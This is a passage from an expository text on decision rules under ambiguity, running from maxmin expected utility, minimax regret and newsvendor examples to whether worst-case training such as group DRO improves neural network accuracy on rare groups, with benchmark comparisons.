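Gilboa and Schmeidler turned this explanation into a theorem in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986; journal version 1989). They kept most of the usual conditions for expected utility, including that a person must rank all options consistently and must not prefer an option that is worse in every case.

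Gilboa and Schmeidler relax *independence*, which requires a person who prefers option $f$ to option $g$ also to prefer a coin toss between $f$ and any third option $h$ to a coin toss between $g$ and $h$. Urn B shows why a person might violate it. Betting on black and betting on red are equally good, so under independence a coin toss between the two bets would be no better than betting on red. But the coin toss is a hedge, because it wins half the time whatever the urn contains, while a bet on red may have no chance of winning. They therefore require independence only when $h$ is equally good whatever happens, because such an option can't hedge anything.

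They also assume that a mixture of two equally good options is never worse than either one. Expected utility meets this condition too, since it rates the mixture exactly as highly as its parts. The theorem then shows that a person's preferences satisfy all the conditions exactly when there is a utility function $u$ and a closed convex set $C$ of distributions such that

$$f \text{ is at least as good as } g\iff \min_{P\in C}\mathbb{E}_P\,u(f)\ \ge\ \min_{P\in C}\mathbb{E}_P\,u(g)$$

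If loss is the negative of utility, she minimizes the largest expected loss over $C$. Unless she is indifferent between all options, her preferences determine $C$ uniquely.

The theorem justifies the form of the rule, but it doesn't determine which set a planner should use. The set $C$ is derived from a person's choices and can be much smaller than the set of distributions consistent with the evidence. Ellsberg thought that many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat likelier than in their best estimate, without expecting the worst. His formula gives the best estimate a weight of ρ and the worst case a weight of 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.75 and a best estimate of 50 percent, the formula values a bet on urn B as if it had a 37.5 percent chance of winning. That is the worst case over urns with 37.5 to 62.5 percent black balls, though anything from 0 to 100 percent is consistent with the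 evidence. This narrower range is Huber's contamination model with ε = 0.25 and the best estimate as the reference distribution.

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought worst-case methods from engineering into economics. According to Kuhn and colleagues, they adapted robust control, a method for designing systems that still work when their parameters vary, to find policies that perform well even if the economic model is wrong in any of a range of ways.

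### One bad forecast out of five

Bayesians, who follow Savage in expressing all uncertainty as probabilities, object that the minimax rule ignores every distribution but the worst. Suppose the baker thinks any of five forecasts of next year's trade could be right, and a caterer offers to buy all her bread on terms that fix her loss. The table gives her expected loss per morning.

| | Forecast 1 | Forecast 2 | Forecast 3 | Forecast 4 | Forecast 5 |
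|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the shop | €1 | €1 | €1 | €1 | €21 |
| Sell to the caterer | €20 | €20 | €20 | €20 | €20 |

Under the minimax rule she sells to the caterer, which is €19 worse under four forecasts and €1 better under the fifth. Averaging over the forecasts, she would sell only if she thought the fifth was more than 95 percent likely.

Bayesians ask why someone who can list the forecasts can't also say how likely each one is. Rough weights would be enough for her to combine the five forecasts into one distribution and solve an ordinary stochastic program. Andersson, Jörnsten and colleagues (2013), in *A maximum entropy approach to the newsvendor problem with partial information*, make a similar point about a retailer in California. She would order nothing if she prepared for a massive slide in the San Andreas Fault, but most retailers accept that risk.

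Defenders of minimax reply that the weights are often arbitrary. Suppose someone can pay 60 cents for a bet that wins €1 if two balls drawn from urn B have the same colour, with the first ball put back before the second draw. If she considers every number of black balls from 0 to 100 equally likely, the probability of a match is 67 percent, and she takes the bet. If she assumes that a fair coin toss decided the colour of each ball, the probability is 50.5 percent, and she declines. Both priors treat the colours alike, and neither is obviously the right way to express ignorance.

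A decision based on a prior also has no guarantee if the prior is wrong. If the urn holds 50 balls of each colour, the person with the first prior loses 10 cents per bet on average, although she expected to gain 7. A minimax decision-maker declines the bet because the worst-case probability of a match is 50 percent. Andersson and colleagues accept that any choice of weights on a set of distributions is subjective.

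But the boundary of the set can be arbitrary too. If the baker drops the fifth forecast, her worst-case loss from running the shop falls from €21 to €1 and her decision reverses. So to use the minimax rule she still has to judge the fifth forecast, and she can only call it possible or impossible. The reply is stronger when the boundary can be set statistically, as it can when the set guards against an unlucky sample. If the set allows for a future change, someone has to choose either its boundary or its weights by judgement, and a rough weight is often easier to defend than a sharp boundary.

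### Measuring regret instead of loss

In 1951 Savage proposed minimizing the largest *regret*, the difference between a decision's expected loss and the lowest expected loss achievable with knowledge of the distribution. The baker's largest regret is €1 if she runs the shop and €19 if she sells to the caterer, so she keeps the shop.

Perakis and Roels (2008), in *Regret in the Newsvendor Model with Partial Information*, worked out such orders for a seller who knows, for example, only the mean and variance of demand. If $\pi(q)$ is the profit from ordering $q$, she solves

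$$\min_q\ \max_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \Big\{\max_z\ \mathbb{E}_P\,\pi(z)-\mathbb{E}_P\,\pi(q)\Big\}$$

The two rules can give very different orders. Suppose the baker sells cakes for €10 that cost her €4, and knows only that demand averages 100 and lies between 0 and 200. For any order, the worst distribution has 200 customers on half the days and none on the others. Each cake then brings in €5 on average, which is more than it costs, so under the minimax rule she bakes 200. If a cake cost €5.01, she would bake none. The order that minimizes her largest regret is 120, by a formula that Zhu, Zhang and Ye (2006) completed in *Newsvendor Optimization with Limited Distribution Information* after finding gaps in Perakis and Roels's version. Baking 120 instead of 200 reduces her largest regret from €400 to €94, but also reduces her guaranteed average profit from €200 to €120.

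If the baker also knows the standard deviation, the distributions that cause the most regret have only two possible values, as they did for Scarf. She chooses the order at which her largest regret from baking too many equals her largest regret from baking too few. For cakes that cost 10 cents, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, that order is 214. If about 100 customers come almost every day, she wastes 114 cakes, which cost €11. If 271 customers come on 3 percent of days and 95 on the rest, she should have baked 271. The 57 additional cakes would have earned 0.03 × €10 − €0.10 = €0.20 each on average, again €11 in total.

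The largest regret also depends on which options are available. Suppose plan A loses €0 in a quiet year and €10 in a busy one, and plan B loses €8 and €3. A's largest regret is €7 and B's is €8, so the baker picks A. Then she learns of plan C, which loses €20 in a quiet year and nothing in a busy one. A's largest regret rises to €10 and B's stays at €8, so she switches to B because of a plan she doesn't choose.

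Zhu and colleagues add that €100 of regret matters little if the lowest achievable cost is €1,000 and a great deal if it is €200. They therefore minimize the largest ratio of a decision's expected cost to the lowest achievable. In one of their examples, ordering 918 units minimizes the largest regret but could cost 2.03 times the lowest achievable. Ordering 911 units limits the ratio to 1.65.

### Entropy, averages and optimism

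A planner can also choose a single distribution from the set and optimize for it. Andersson and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy. When the mean and variance are known, this is the normal distribution, or close to it if demand can't be negative and the standard deviation is small compared with the mean.

To test this choice, they drew 100,000 random demand distributions for each of three costs. Each distribution had ten values between 0 and 300, with random probabilities. They calculated how much expected profit each rule lost compared with a seller who knew the distribution. The amounts below are in multiples of the selling price and assume that unsold goods are worthless.

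| Cost as a share of price | Expected profit if the distribution is known | Loss, Scarf's rule | Loss, minimax regret | Loss, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 66.2 | 1.14 | 2.13 | **0.49** |
| 50% | 28.2 | 1.01 | 0.93 | **0.72** |
| 80% | 6.1 | 2.55 | 1.90 | **0.51** |

Maximum entropy also lost the least at the 95th and 99th percentiles of the loss. Andersson and colleagues explain that their procedure almost never produces a distribution close to those where the other two rules are better. The result therefore depends on their random draws, which act as a prior. A planner who accepted that prior could average the distributions that fit her mean and variance and order for that average distribution. Andersson and colleagues show that no rule based only on the mean and variance does better on average. Their simulated demand also never exceeds 300, so the experiment can't test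 how the rules perform under heavy tails, where Das and colleagues found that Scarf's orders did well for high-margin goods.

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed weighing the best case against the worst. The planner picks a degree of optimism α between 0 and 1 and minimizes α times the lowest expected loss in the set plus (1 − α) times the highest. Chen and Xie (2020), in *Regret in the Newsvendor Model with Demand and Yield Randomness*, apply this rule to a seller who may receive less than she ordered. They know of only one earlier newsvendor paper that optimizes for the best case, and they attribute this scarcity to the non-convex problems that such optimization typically creates. The rule also provides no basis for choosing α, and it ignores every expected loss between the two extremes.

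The next table compares the rules for the baker, with a mean of 100, a standard deviation of 30 and a price of €10. The last three columns are for cakes that cost 10 cents.

| Rule | Order, cost €4 | Order, cost €0.10 | Largest regret | Lowest expected profit | Expected profit if demand is normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarf's (worst case) | 106 | 248 | €15 | **€960** | €975 |
| Minimax regret | 105 | 214 | **€11** | €959 | €979 |
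| Hurwicz, α = ½ | 100 | 203 | €14 | €958 | €980 |
| Maximum entropy | 108 | 170 | €25 | €952 | **€982** |

For the cheap cakes, the orders differ by up to 78, but every rule's expected profit is within about €8 of the best in each of the last two columns. Zhu and colleagues found something similar in an example with a mean demand of 900. When stock was so expensive that ordering saved almost nothing, Scarf's rule gave 222 units and minimax regret gave 378. Their largest regrets were $136 and $104 respectively, on a total cost of about $13,700.

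### Disliking ambiguity and having reason to

Kuhn and colleagues support the worst-case criterion with evidence that people dislike unknown probabilities when they invest, buy insurance or bid at auctions, and that rhesus monkeys dislike them when they gamble for juice. These findings suggest that some planners would be comfortable with the criterion, but a common preference can still be a mistake. The evidence also doesn't show that people assume the worst. Some of the people Ellsberg questioned consistently preferred the urn with unknown probabilities, and he considered them just as reasonable as those who avoided it.

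The statistician Howard Raiffa used a coin to argue that such preferences are mistaken. Suppose a person will bet on black if the coin lands heads and on red if it lands tails. Before the toss, her chance of winning is one half with either urn, so she is indifferent between them. After the toss, whichever side comes up, she would pay to use urn A. She would therefore pay for a switch that she considered worthless before the toss, although she has learned nothing about the urns. Ellsberg answered that Raiffa had changed the choice, since the coin adds a hedge that the original bets don't have. The hedge explains why she is indifferent before the toss, but she would still pay to switch afterwards.

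Ellsberg based his case for these preferences on people who kept them after understanding that they violated Savage's conditions, rather than on how common the preferences are. He reported that Savage was one of these people. Their choices carry some weight, because Savage's test of a rational rule was whether a person who thinks about it wants to follow it. The group was small, though, and consisted largely of economists and statisticians at seminars.

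A planner who decides for other people has a further reason to consider the worst case. A dam engineer can show residents a bound that holds for every distribution in a stated set. The residents can rely on it without sharing her prior, as long as they agree that the set is wide enough.

### When the choice of rule hardly matters

When the baker had to prepare for the "quiet" and "busy" distributions, baking 20 loaves had the lowest worst-case loss. It also has the lowest maximum regret, €2, compared with €12 for 10 loaves and €10 for 30. If she weights the two distributions by probability, 20 is best whenever "busy" has a probability between one sixth and four fifths. Under Hurwicz's rule, 20 is best for any α below five sixths. Within these ranges, she can bake 20 loaves without deciding which rule is right.

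They agree because 20 loaves is nearly the best choice under both distributions. In general, suppose a decision $x$ has a regret of at most δ under every distribution in the set. Then for any other decision $x'$ and every $P$ in the set,

$$\mathbb{E}_P\,\ell(x,Z)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_P\,\ell(x',Z)+\delta$$

Taking the maximum over $P$ on both sides shows that the worst-case loss of $x$ is within δ of the lowest possible. Taking a weighted average shows the same for the expected loss under any prior, and a similar argument covers Hurwicz's mixture of the best and worst cases. A decision with a small largest regret is therefore close to optimal by all of these standards. In the five-forecast example, running the shop has a largest regret of €1, so by the minimax standard it is only €1 worse than selling to the caterer.

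When the set is small, some decision always has low regret under every distribution in it. If every decision's expected loss under each distribution in the set is within η of its expected loss under the reference distribution, then the decision that is best under the reference distribution has regret of at most 2η throughout the set. Sets that account only for sampling error shrink as data accumulate, so with enough data the rules lead to nearly the same expected loss.

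## Does worst-case training help neural networks on real shifts?

Preparing for the worst case gains little when the minimax rule and a plain average lead to nearly the same decision. Some researchers argue that this usually happens with classifiers and large neural networks, even when the ambiguity set is large. Others report that worst-case training greatly improves accuracy on rare groups. Comparisons published since 2021 mostly find a real gain when the developer can identify the groups, but simple resampling achieves most of it. The gain is often small or absent on naturally occurring shifts.

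### Errors under free reweighting

An opponent who may reweight single cases leaves classifiers in the order of their ordinary error rates, as Hu and colleagues proved. For an error rate $p$ and a chi-square radius $r$, the full formula is

$$\text{worst-case error}=\begin{cases}p+\sqrt{r\,p(1-p)} & \text{if } p\le\frac{1}{1+r}\\[2pt] 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Worst-case error rises with the ordinary error rate $p$ until it reaches 1, when the opponent has put all the probability on the errors. With a radius of 9, the size needed to cover every group that makes up a tenth of the data, a classifier with an error rate of 5 percent has a worst-case error of 70 percent. Every classifier that errs on at least 10 percent of cases has a worst-case error of 100 percent, so the criterion doesn't distinguish between them. A developer who chose her training settings by worst-case error would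 therefore pick the ones with the lowest ordinary error.

The order can change if the opponent has to treat all cases in a group alike. Suppose a rare group makes up a tenth of the data and the radius is 1:

| Classifier | Error, common group | Error, rare group | Ordinary error | Worst case, single cases reweighted | Worst case, groups reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 50% | **5%** | **27%** | 20% |
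| B | 8% | 8% | 8% | 35% | **8%** |

When only the groups' shares can change, the worst-case error is the ordinary error plus $\sqrt r$ times the standard deviation of the groups' error rates, as long as the radius $r$ isn't too large. B has the same error rate in every group, so changing the shares doesn't affect its error.

In Hu and colleagues' tests, reweighting individual cases achieved the lowest worst-case training loss, as intended, but the gain didn't carry over to the error rate. On the adult data set, the worst-case error over changes in class proportions was 30.4 percent for both ERM and reweighting individual cases.

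The theorem is about the largest error over a whole ball of distributions. It doesn't rule out that reweighting individual cases helps a particular group, as it did for Duchi and Namkoong's typewritten digits.

### Networks that fit every training case

Large networks often fit every training case, which leaves the opponent no loss to reweight. But many networks fit the data, and the weights on the cases might still influence which one training finds. Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested this in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*

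A small example shows what to expect. A developer trains a logistic classifier with one feature on two cases, one from each class, at 0 and 4, and gives the case at 4 a hundred times the weight of the other. The table shows the class boundary that minimizes the loss for a given slope $w$.

| Slope | Boundary, equal weights | Boundary, weights 1 and 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.77 |
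| 100 | 2.00 | 1.98 |

Multiplying a case's loss by 100 has about the same effect as lowering its score by $\ln 100$, or 4.6. When the slope is steep, that shift corresponds to a tiny distance. Because both cases are on the correct side, the logistic loss keeps falling as the slope grows, so training keeps steepening it and the effect of the weights fades. For linear classifiers, Soudry and colleagues had proved that the boundary approaches the one with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest training cases, and that boundary depends only on where the cases lie.

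Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of weighting also fades in real networks. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, making 1,000 passes through 10,000 small photographs, and tried 17 settings that weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights changed how often the networks answered "dog". By the end, the answers had no clear relation to the weights. On average, 82 percent of the 17 differently weighted networks agreed on a test photograph, compared with 78 percent of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the first uses majority votes of nine networks per setting, which removes some of the noise. The weights also lost their influence when Byrd and Lipton trained BERT to recognize paraphrases.

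Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved a similar result for the squared loss instead of the logistic loss in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. Suppose a linear model has three parameters, all starting at zero, and must give 1 for the input (1, 0, 1) and 0 for the input (0, 1, 1). Whatever the weights, each training step adds some multiple of each input to the parameters. The only combination of the two inputs that fits both examples is (2/3, −1/3, 1/3), so ERM and any reweighting that drives the training error to zero must end there.

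The proof covers weights that change during training, as in group DRO. In a check on six handwritten digits (five 0s and one 1), ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same model. Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide networks, where the gap between the predictions of reweighted training and ERM shrinks to zero as the width grows. They assume that training continues indefinitely and that every case keeps some positive weight. These very wide networks also behave almost like linear models, whereas practical networks change their internal features as they learn. The result is therefore strong reason for caution about reweighting, but it doesn't prove that reweighting fails in every real network.

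### Memorizing the exceptions

If weights don't determine which network training produces, some other factor must, and it can increase error on rare groups. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found that making a model much larger than needed to fit the data can raise its error on minority groups while lowering its average error. They attribute this to a tendency of training to find solutions that memorize fewer examples.

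In the Waterbirds dataset, the background agrees with the type of bird in 95 percent of the 4,795 training images, so a network that relies on the background has to memorize about 240 exceptions. If the bird's shape is too unclear to use in 10 percent of images, a network that relies on shape has to memorize about 480, so relying on the background takes less memorization. Giving more weight to the images whose background doesn't match the bird doesn't change how many images either network has to memorize.

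Another approach is to discard images from the larger groups until all four groups are the same size. The smallest group has 56 images, so the balanced subset has 224, and the background is misleading in half of them. A model that relied on the background would have to memorize those 112 images, while one that relied on shape would have to memorize about 22. Sagawa and colleagues found that large models trained on such subsets achieved low minority error, whereas upweighting the minority failed. The drawback is that this method discards most of the training data.

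### How to make the weights count

The usual reply to the interpolation argument is to keep the network from fitting all the training data. A penalty on large parameters stops the slope in the example from growing, and early stopping has a similar effect. This is why group DRO beat ERM by a wide margin on CelebA only with strong regularization or early stopping. Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on squared parameters restored part of the weights' effect. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not, because it doesn't discourage large parameters.

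They objected that the same weight then has different effects at different penalty strengths. In the example, a weight of 100 moves the boundary by 1.2 at a slope of 2 and by 0.23 at a slope of 10. A developer who has worked out that a group should count a hundred times as much can't tell how strong a penalty will produce that effect. Zhai and colleagues add that a penalty helps only if it is strong enough to noticeably lower accuracy on the training data.

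Theoretical work has also clarified how importance weights affect a network before training converges. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, analysed this effect through the margins that gradient descent produces. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) summarizes findings that, after a finite number of steps, the benefit of weighting depends on how the weights change the margin and how well they match the training distribution to the target.

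This suggests changing the margins directly. In the example, if the loss divides the rare case's score by 3, the two cases balance when the rare one is three times as far from the boundary as the other. The boundary then settles at 1 instead of 2 and stays there however steep the slope becomes. Zhai and colleagues call for new loss functions because the weights lose their effect under the ordinary ones.

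The interpolation argument also doesn't apply when the adversary can alter the inputs. A network that fits every training image may still fail on a slightly altered one, so its worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball can be large even when its training loss is zero.

### New hospitals and new styles of picture

Two benchmarks from 2020 and 2021 tested robust methods, including group DRO, on environments that were missing from the training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed from seven image collections. A model might be trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons, then tested on sketches. They tried the same number of random hyperparameter settings for each method and compared three ways of choosing among the trained models: by accuracy on held-out cases from the training environments, on a training environment left out entirely, or on cases from the test environment. No method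 beat a carefully tuned ERM by more than one percentage point on average.

Koh, Sagawa and their co-authors built the WILDS benchmark from shifts that had occurred in practice, such as tissue images from a new hospital. They chose each method's settings using environments that appeared in neither the training nor the test data. Group DRO reached 68 percent accuracy on the new hospital's images, compared with 70 percent for ERM. In detecting toxic comments, where the groups were known in advance, its worst-group accuracy was 70 percent, against 56 percent for ERM. Zhai and colleagues summarize the results on the two benchmarks by saying that in most cases none of the methods improved on ERM.

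Group DRO's guarantee covers any mixture of the training groups, which is consistent with its different results on the hospitals and the comments. A new hospital isn't a mixture of the old ones, while the comments came from groups already in the training data.

### Known groups and a planted cue

Most favourable results come from data sets such as Waterbirds, where one known cue misleads the network. Even there, it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the worst-case training itself. Idrissi and colleagues reported in 2021 that drawing each group or class equally often was competitive with more elaborate methods. They also found that group labels matter more for choosing a model's settings than for training it.

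We can check this against a table by Park and colleagues, which gives worst-group accuracies in percent. The first three rows come from Yang and colleagues' 2023 benchmark, and Park's team ran the experiment for the last. The resampling method is ordinary training that draws under-represented cases more often.

| Data set | ERM | Resampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 77.7 | **78.6** |
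| CelebA | 62.6 | 87.4 | **89.0** |
| MetaShift (photographs) | 82.6 | **85.6** | **85.6** |
| Coloured digits | 30.9 | 72.2 | **73.1** |

Resampling achieved at least nine tenths of group DRO's gain on every data set. The remaining differences are at most 1.6 points, about the same as the variation between training runs. The gains range from 3 to 42 points and are largest where the cue misleads ERM most.

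In 2022, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed training a network with ERM and then retraining only its final layer on a small set in which every group is equally large. They argue that ordinary training already extracts the useful features but gives the misleading ones too much weight in the final layer. In a comparison by Jo and colleagues, a version that takes its balanced set from the training data reached 90.2 percent accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, against 90.6 for group DRO, and had higher average accuracy, 97.0 percent against 92.7. On CelebA its worst-group accuracy was only 80.7 percent, against 89.3 for group DRO. So the features that ERM learns are sometimes good enough, but a method that trains the whole network can do better.

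Methods that beat group DRO on one benchmark can also do worse than plain ERM on another. In Park and colleagues' table, two recent methods, PDE and ElRep, have worst-group accuracies of 90.3 and 88.8 percent on Waterbirds, compared with 78.6 percent for group DRO. On MetaShift they reach 78.1 and 72.1 percent, both below plain ERM. The Waterbirds results come from the papers on each method, while the MetaShift results come from runs under the 2023 benchmark's settings, so careful tuning for Waterbirds may explain part of the contrast.

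### Spreadsheets and changed relationships

Much of the data in hospitals, banks and government is stored in tables. In 2022, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt compared robust methods with ensembles of decision trees on eight tabular data sets, using more than 340,000 combinations of models and settings. The tree ensembles, trained in the ordinary way, were as accurate on the worst subgroup as methods designed for robustness, and their results depended less on the settings. This suggests that changing the type of model can improve accuracy on the worst subgroup as much as changing the training objective.

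Liu, Wang, Cui and Namkoong (2023) studied which kinds of shift occur in tabular data. Across five data sets and 86,000 combinations, the most common shift was a change in the relation between the inputs and the outcome, rather than in the mix of inputs. For example, two people with the same schooling and occupation may earn different amounts in different states.

When the relation between features and outcome changes, worst-case training can only hedge. Suppose that 70 percent of people with a certain record have the outcome in the training data, but only 30 percent do in a new state. A model that always predicts the outcome for these people errs on 30 percent of them in the training data and 70 percent in the new state. If the ambiguity set contains both distributions, the model with the lowest worst-case error guesses at random and errs on half of them in both places. A little new data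 helps more with this kind of shift than a better objective does. With 100 labelled cases from the new state, a developer would almost certainly notice that the relation has reversed, and could reduce the error there to 30 percent.

### Eight images of the minority

Delzer and Bender ran their 2026 comparison under much harder conditions than the usual benchmarks. Every data set except Follicles, a medical one, had 800 training images, with only eight in a minority group, and 200 validation images, with only two in a minority group. They trained a network with ERM from a random start and then applied each correction method to that same network.

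The table shows worst-group test accuracy in percent. In the two-sided versions, the cue agrees with the class in 98 percent of images of both classes. In the one-sided versions, the cue is tied to only one class. The methods that needed group labels received the correct ones. In the last column, a diffusion model (a type of image generator) alters each training image until the network's prediction changes. A teacher then checks whether the true class has also changed, and the images whose class is unchanged join the training data.

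| Data set | ERM | Final layer retrained | Group DRO | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two-sided | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | **88.3** |
| Squares, one-sided | 12.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 | **78.0** |
| Smiling, two-sided | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | **51.2** |
| Smiling, one-sided | 1.0 | 1.5 | 42.7 | **84.4** |
| Blond hair, two-sided | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | **52.1** |
| Blond hair, one-sided | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.0 | **67.9** |
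| Tumour tissue, two-sided | 9.2 | 23.0 | **53.9** | 45.9 |
| Tumour tissue, one-sided | 42.1 | 60.5 | **75.6** | 36.2 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | **70.8** | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Group DRO improved on ERM in eight of the nine rows, often by more than 30 points, which is evidence that worst-case training can produce a different network. The two gains on blond hair are too small to count, since the worst group in that test set has only 165 images and a gain of 1.2 points amounts to two images. Group DRO also needed several hundred passes through the data, and sometimes more than a thousand.

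The final-layer results illustrate the interpolation argument. For most of the data sets, the network already classified all 32 images in the balanced set correctly, so its loss was close to zero, which left little for retraining to correct. On Follicles, the network classified only 81.6 percent of the 372 images in the balanced set correctly, and retraining raised the average accuracy over the groups from 72.5 to 82.7 percent.

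The method with generated images had advantages over the others. Its teacher, a network trained on balanced data that stood in for a human expert, supplied information about cases that were rare in the training set. Bender also helped develop the method. Group DRO was at a disadvantage because developers normally use it from the start of training, before the network has fitted its few minority cases.

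### Why the results differ

Access to group labels for choosing the settings is probably the largest cause. When validation data come from the training distribution, relying on the misleading cue improves the validation score. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, in regression, relying less on such a cue can raise a model's loss on unshifted data. In Delzer and Bender's two-sided Squares data, ERM reached 97.5 percent accuracy on the validation images and 51.1 percent on a balanced test set. A developer who selects by average accuracy would keep that network, while one with group labels would see that it misclassifies all of the minority's validation images.

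But the labels only help if each group has enough validation cases. With two validation images, a group's accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. A network that is right on 40 percent of the group has a 16 percent chance of getting both images right. If a developer tries 20 such networks and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets both right is 97 percent. Delzer and Bender saw this effect with Follicles. Based on the validation data, they chose a setting of one method with an average group accuracy of 76.6 percent, although a nearly identical setting would have reached 81.1 percent.

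Tuning also affects how strong the ERM baseline is, which may be one reason group DRO's advantage on Waterbirds was much smaller in the 2023 benchmark than in the original paper. In that benchmark, ERM's worst-group accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 4.7 points, about half of group DRO's advantage. A paper that carefully tunes its own method but takes its competitors' numbers from elsewhere can easily report a gain of that size.

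The third cause is the benchmarks, which usually plant one binary cue, give the developer its label and keep each group unchanged. Jo and colleagues changed the last of these conditions by testing on blond men with glasses, and group DRO fell to about 60 percent. The final-layer method also fell, from 80.7 to 50.3 percent, as did PDE, from 91.0 to 56.3, and LISA, which blends training images from different groups, from 89.3 to 60.6. All of these methods had learned to handle the shift in the benchmark but handled a similar one poorly.

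### Larger models

These comparisons used networks such as ResNet-50 and BERT, which have roughly 25 million and 110 million parameters, far fewer than the language models of 2026. The interpolation argument applies to larger models only when their training loss approaches zero. A language model trained to predict the next word of a huge text collection never reaches zero loss, because many continuations are possible, so weights on different kinds of text should keep their effect. But a large model fine-tuned on a few thousand labelled cases can memorize them, and Byrd and Lipton's BERT result suggests that the effect of the weights would fade if training went on long enough. Worst-case training on people's preferences between answers also happens during fine-tuning, so its gains may depend on when the developer stops training.

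### A test that could decide

A fair test would use shifts that happened in practice, and the developers would state beforehand which groups or changes they were preparing for. ERM, resampling, final-layer retraining and worst-case training would all get the same number of hyperparameter settings and the same labelled examples for choosing among them. The test would be run both with and without group labels at validation, because many developers don't have them.

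The test groups would also have to be large enough. If two methods are each about 80 percent accurate and are tested on separate samples of a group, distinguishing a 3-point gap from chance takes about 1,400 cases per sample. Testing both methods on the same cases would take fewer. Many of the rare groups in the usual benchmarks have fewer than 1,400 cases.

Worst-case training would be justified if it beat resampling by more than the variation between runs on most of these shifts. If the two stayed as close as they are in the 2023 benchmark, developers could balance their data instead, and would do better to put the effort into finding the groups and collecting more cases from them.
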